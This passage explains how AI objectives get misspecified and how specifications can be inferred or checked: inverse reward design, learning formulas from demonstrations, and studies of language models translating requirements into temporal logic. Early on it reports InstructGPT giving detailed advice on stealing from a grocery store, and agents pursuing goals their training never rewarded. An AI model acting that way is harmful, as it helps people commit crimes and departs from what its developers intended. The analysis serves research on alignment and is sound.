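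In the game with keys and chests, agents are rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it makes sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The extra keys earned nothing and delayed the reward, so the problem was in what the agents had learned.

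If people gave the rewards, investigators need to know what those people rewarded. OpenAI used human ratings to train its language model InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suspected goal misgeneralisation. They thought the model might have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed. Without the ratings for similar questions, the case remains undecided.

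*Outer vs inner misalignment* adds that there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to a very different environment, which makes the score there debatable. It suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The rewards were at fault if correcting a few of them would have been enough, while the learner's biases were at fault if the misbehaviour would have persisted under almost any correction.

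One system can have both faults. Suppose the warehouse reward penalises hitting people but not brushing past them at full speed, and everyone in training wears an orange vest. The trained robot brushes past staff without penalty, and it runs into a visitor in a grey coat even though the reward penalises collisions. Adding a reward term for keeping a distance would make the robot give staff more room, but it could still hit the visitor. Adding visitors to the training would stop the collisions, but the robot would then brush past visitors as well.

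Minimax regret training would have the same limitation, since it depends on the reward being right in the rare situations the adversary picks out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may well have got the reward wrong there. In that case, the method would train the robot to pursue the mistaken reward more reliably.

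## Can specifications be inferred from people or written by language models?

A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, and the reward is most likely to be wrong in other situations. A learning system normally treats the reward as equally reliable in all of them. If the system had information about which situations the designer considered, it could follow the reward in those and act more cautiously elsewhere.

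### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this idea into a method. They treat the written reward as evidence about the true reward instead of as its definition. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". V is the average true return, in that environment, of the behaviour that the written reward produces. The number β is high if designers rarely choose badly. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

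P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) · P(true reward)

The last factor is how likely that true reward seemed before anyone saw the written one.

In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A simplified version shows what the robot can infer. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 1. On the training map, the robot can cross two squares of grass and arrive in 4 steps, or stay on dirt and arrive in 6. The engineer could write a reward that favours either route, and she writes one that keeps the robot on dirt.

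If grass is harmless, crossing it has a true return of −4 and going round has −6. With β = 1, the probability that she would write this reward is 12%. If each square of grass subtracts 3 from the true return, crossing has a true return of −10, and the probability is 98%. An initially undecided robot should now be 89% sure that she dislikes grass.

The training map has no lava, so the designer's reward is an equally good choice whether a square of lava is worth −10 or +10. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from that reward, and both values remain equally likely.

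This uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a new map has a 5-step route over one square of lava and an 8-step route around it. The two possible values of lava average 0, so a robot that maximises its average return scores the lava route at −5 and the detour at −8, and crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. The lava route's score then falls to −15, while the detour, which crosses no lava, stays at −8, so the robot takes the detour.

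They tested this on simulated maps, with lava only on the test maps. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava, unlike a robot that took the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no indicator for lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The written reward then depended on the classifier's labels instead of directly on the measurements, so the robot had more trouble working out which other rewards would have produced the same behaviour.

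The caution has a price. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

The worst case also depends on how engineers describe the terrain. Suppose the robot records whether a trip is free of lava. Every training trip was lava-free, so this feature's value could again be −10 or +10. The detour now has a worst case of −18, while the lava route scores −5, so the cautious robot drives into the lava. To avoid this, the engineers have to measure each feature against a reference point. The researchers got their best results by using the average from training. In this example, that makes the robot choose the detour again.

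### When the designer was wrong from the start

The method assumes that the written reward works well in the environment the designer considered, but the warehouse reward does not work well there because it gives 8 for cutting across a pedestrian's path and 3 for waiting.

Suppose the robot compares two possibilities, that the manager does not mind this or that the manager would put the harm at 20. With β = 1, the formula makes the first about 3.2 million times as likely, so the robot wrongly treats the manager's oversight as a preference.

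Lowering β to 0.1, which assumes a less reliable designer, cuts those odds to 3.4 to 1. But it also lowers confidence in the correct inference about grass from 89% to 57%. No value of β can distinguish a reward that omits something by mistake from one that omits it on purpose if both produce the same behaviour in training.

Knox and colleagues found in their audit of driving rewards that such mistakes are common enough to matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and leaves out systematic bias, and they did not test it on real designers. Their method also requires the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates.

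One way to get better evidence of what designers want is to ask them for less at a time. *Inverse Reward Design* starts from a single reward meant to suit all the training environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead lets designers write a separate reward for each environment, then combines these into one. It reports that this is easier for designers and gives better results overall.

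Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, instead ask the designer to choose between rewards. In their example, a traveller adjusts the reward of another flight-booking program until it picks the $7 non-stop flight she wants, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights. From her final reward, the program can infer only that the non-stop flight was best. It therefore asks her to choose between two rewards that ignore stops, one that would book an $8 daytime flight and one that would book a $6 overnight flight. She wants neither flight, but by choosing the $8 one she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

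In simulations, small sets of options led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did after as few as five questions. A simulated designer answered the questions. Mindermann and colleagues note that the method cannot learn the value of a feature, such as lava, that is absent from the training environment.

### Learning a formula from demonstrations

A program can also learn a formula from examples. The warehouse staff could steer the robot by hand while the program records which labels, such as "person", "in_walkway" and "looked", are true at each step. The program would then search a list of candidate formulas for one that is true of every recorded run.

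Too many formulas pass this test. The formula "true" accepts every run, recorded or not. A very long formula could list the recorded runs and reject all others, even a recorded trip with one extra second of waiting. The program therefore needs some preference among formulas, such as for short ones that accept few runs beyond the recorded ones. Examples of bad behaviour also help.

The table shows three candidates. In the first two runs, the staff demonstrate good behaviour:

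| Run, always ending in a delivery | F delivered | F delivered ∧ G ¬(person ∧ in_walkway) | F delivered ∧ (¬in_walkway U looked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, waits for a packer to pass, crosses | true | true | true |
| Looks, finds the walkway empty, crosses | true | true | true |
| Crosses in front of a packer without looking | true | false | false |
| Looks, then crosses in front of a packer anyway | true | false | true |
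| Crosses an empty walkway without looking | true | true | false |

If the staff mark the third run as bad, the program can rule out "F delivered" but still cannot determine whether the rule is about people or about looking. Only a run like one of the last two can distinguish these possibilities, and careful staff would never demonstrate the fourth.

Even if only ten runs were possible and the staff had labelled three, each of the other seven could be good or bad, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 sets of acceptable runs, each with its own formula. Each further label halves that number, but a real robot has far more possible runs than anyone could label. The demonstrations also contain coincidences. If nobody happened to drive near the fire exit, the demonstrations are consistent with a rule against blocking it, a rule against going near anything red, or no rule at all.

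### How well do language models translate requirements?

People usually state rules in ordinary language. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the language model GPT-4o could translate 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into linear temporal logic. It translated 49 of them (44%) correctly. It identified 98.5% of the basic statements, so most of its errors came from combining them.

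Ma and colleagues built a tool, REQ2LTL, in which a language model breaks a sentence into a tree of basic statements, relations such as "until" and scopes such as "always". Fixed rules then turn the tree into a formula. The researchers report 88.4% accuracy on aerospace requirements.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six later models 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each. On a single attempt, accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Newer models have since replaced these, but one recurring mistake is worth knowing. A requirement allowed manual override except under two special conditions, and a typical translation had this form:

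G((selected ∧ ¬condition₁ ∧ ¬condition₂) → X override_allowed)

This formula requires the system to allow override when neither condition holds. It does not forbid override when one of them does, which was the point of the exception. The models got this requirement right in only 17% of attempts. The same mistake in a warehouse rule that the robot may enter the walkway except when somebody is on it could leave the robot free to enter at any time.

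Companies that want to keep their requirements private may prefer to run smaller models on their own computers. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) adds several aids to such models, including similar worked examples, a filter that blocks ungrammatical output and a program that looks for contradictions. On 70 common requirements, the best of the four models tested improved its score from 68.5% to 78.6%, and a weaker one from 7.1% to 40.0%.

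Checking requirements for contradictions can expose a mistranslation, but only if the mistranslated requirement conflicts with another one. In one test, the requirements were that every request must be granted, that no request shall be granted, and that some request will be made. The model mistranslated the second as "no request is ever made", and the checker found that this conflicted with the third. Without the third requirement, the checker would have found no conflict, because a system that never receives a request satisfies the other two.

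### One sentence, two formulas

Some of the answers that count as wrong are reasonable readings. The benchmark that Andresel and colleagues used includes the sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." In the warehouse, this could be "Whenever the camera and the laser do not work, the robot eventually stops." Two formulas fit:

G(¬(camera ∧ laser) → F stopped)

G((¬camera ∧ ¬laser) → F stopped)

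The upper formula requires the robot to stop if either sensor fails, while the lower one requires it to stop only if both fail at the same time. The benchmark counts only the upper formula as correct. LTLGuard produced the upper formula when its stored examples included a nearly identical sentence with that translation, and the lower one when the researchers removed such examples.

Without the overlapping examples, LTLGuard matched the expert's formula for 50.0% of the benchmark's 36 requirements, and its score rose to 63.9% when the researchers also accepted plausible alternatives. Neither figure measures how often a user would get the intended rule. A manager who wants the robot to stop after any sensor failure needs the upper formula, even if the lower one is also plausible.

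In a similar case from the aerospace study, one requirement lists four navigation computations and states that in a certain mode the output "will be set" to one of them. GPT-4o's formula requires this immediately, while the reference formula requires it eventually. Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's formula as an error because the real system may need time. But the requirement does not mention a delay, and the reference formula would allow one of an hour.

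Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, wrote 1,100 examples to test how well language models translate sentences into a logic about what groups of agents can achieve. Where a sentence has two readings, their answer key includes both. Measured accuracy also depended on who marked the answers. Among the language models used as markers, the strongest proprietary ones agreed least with human experts because they rejected too many faithful paraphrases.

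### Asking first, or checking afterwards

A translator that detects an ambiguity can ask the user about it. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for missing times, numbers and conditions, then for phrases with several meanings, and asks about each. On one standard set of requirements, its output matched the reference formula 67.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier method. The earlier method had no answers from users to work with, but general-purpose models that could also ask questions matched the reference at most 45.7% of the time.

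The specialists who answered had not written the requirements, so they had to decide what the author probably meant. Two people's answers about the same requirement led to matching formulas 87.2% of the time.

Even a clear requirement can go astray in translation. In the worked example of Fang and colleagues, the user wants a signal x₂ to decrease by 0.5 during the 30 seconds after another signal, x₁, first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is:

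F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

By the usual rules, G[0,30] covers the first 30 seconds of the run rather than the 30 seconds after x₁ exceeds 0.2. If x₁ exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the constraint on x₂ ended 70 seconds earlier. The formula also requires x₂ to be below 0.5 rather than to fall by 0.5. Both errors arose in writing the formula, since the questions had already elicited the right information.

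Checking the output can catch such errors. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a program that translates each formula back into ordinary language, which the user then accepts or corrects by explaining what is wrong. One user wanted a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes, but the program's translation said it would be closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objected, and the program replaced "eventually" with "always" in the formula.

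Ye and Yin tested seven models on 500 requirements, allowing up to ten rounds. For that test, a program played the user and judged the results. They also held 40 sessions per model with real people. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Correct on one attempt | Correct with simulated feedback | Accepted by real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
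| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 97.5% |

The content of the feedback mattered. When the program told Qwen3.8-Max only that its formula was wrong and to try again, accuracy stayed at about 90%. Experts checked 634 accepted formulas and found 629 correct, which supports the automated judge's verdicts.

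Unlike the other columns, the last one shows how often people were satisfied with the restatement. Ye and Yin note that this does not prove that the formula matches the intention. The method suits mistakes like the one about the blind, where an accurate restatement makes the error obvious. It helps less when every sentence looks right but the rule permits something bad. Siu and colleagues' volunteers were no better at spotting such faults in English than in formulas.

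### Testing a specification

Programmers can test a specification on examples, much as they test code, without needing a finished program. Lahiri describes two measures, soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. To estimate both, a tester collects inputs with their correct outputs and checks that the specification accepts them all. The tester then alters the outputs and counts what share of the altered ones the specification rejects.

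Suppose a user asks to remove duplicates from a list and wants every number that occurs more than once removed entirely. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the right output is [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri gives a specification with two conditions: every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the output. The table compares it with a weaker specification, which requires only that no number occurs twice in the output.

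| Output | Weaker specification | Lahiri's specification |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 4], correct | accepts | accepts |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | accepts | rejects |
| [1, 3] | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |
| [1, 3, 3, 4] | rejects | accepts |

Both specifications are sound on this example. The weaker one rejects one of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 25%. Lahiri's rejects three, so its completeness is 75%. Although Lahiri's specification is for removing duplicates, it allows a duplicate in the output because it counts how often a number occurs in the input but doesn't count occurrences in the output. If the tester had not thought of the last row, it would have scored 100%.

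These measures are useful, as with the Dafny contract that an empty list could satisfy, but they are only as good as the examples. Someone who wanted to keep one copy of each number would want [1, 2, 3, 4], and Lahiri's specification would be unsound for them. The tests cannot determine which person is right, and Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

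### Choosing examples that matter

Users have limited patience, so a tool should show them the most informative examples. TiCoder, which Lahiri also describes, has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs for which they produce different outputs. It then asks the user whether a proposed output is right. If the request is to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep the repeated 2.

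In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and found the work less mentally demanding. The effect was large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems, whose requirements are much easier to settle than those of a busy warehouse. TiCoder's questions are also unlikely to reveal a mistake that all its candidate programs share.

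A similar method works for formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* describes how researchers wrote signal temporal logic formulas for dangerous motorway situations using STL Debugger, a tool some of them had helped develop. Given a formula, the tool produces a run that satisfies it. Their early formula for "danger" was too loose, so the tool produced a run in which two vehicles were too far apart to affect each other. They replaced the definition with one based on the safe distance between two moving vehicles.

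The tool can also compare an old formula with a new one by finding a run that satisfies only one of them. For the two readings of the sensor rule, it could produce a run in which the camera fails, the laser keeps working and the robot never stops. The manager could then decide whether that is acceptable without reading either formula.

The researchers then tried the final formulas on 32,398 recorded episodes that they had classed as dangerous. An extended set of formulas matched 96% of these and raised no false alarms, but false alarms were impossible because the researchers had used the same definition of danger to select the episodes and to build the formulas. Testing the definition itself would require people to judge the episodes without knowing the formula's result.

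### Which errors does judging examples remove?

All these methods let people judge examples or restatements instead of writing the whole objective, which removes much of the trouble with notation. Someone who would write F where G is needed can still see that a blind should not open after a minute. Judging examples also suits preferences that people recognise more easily than they can express, such as how close a robot may pass.

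A tool that produces runs also addresses the main weakness of the capture-the-flag experiments, where people had to think of a losing plan themselves. STL Debugger searches for a questionable run, and the person only has to say whether it is acceptable.

People can still misjudge an example. In the TiCoder study, 16% of the developers' judgements were wrong even with the tool's help. An example can also leave out what matters. If the camera's labels miss a crouching worker, a replay built from them shows an empty walkway, and the manager will approve a run that injured someone. Watching the original video would reveal the mistake.

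Errors are hardest to remove when no example reveals them. Inverse reward design makes the robot careful around terrain that was missing from training, although it cannot tell whether that terrain is lava or gold. Demonstrations and translated requirements offer no such protection. If the manager never mentions the fire exit and no run passes it, even a perfect translator will leave it out, and restating the formula will give the manager no reason to object. A language model might know enough about warehouses to ask about fire exits unprompted, but these studies mostly tested whether models could clarify or translate what somebody had already written.

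Judged examples have a lasting advantage over a formula that somebody simply approved because they can be reused as tests. The developers who used TiCoder kept their approved tests to check later versions of the code. A warehouse could likewise keep its accepted and rejected runs and rerun them whenever an engineer rewrites the rule or the robot does something new that the manager dislikes.
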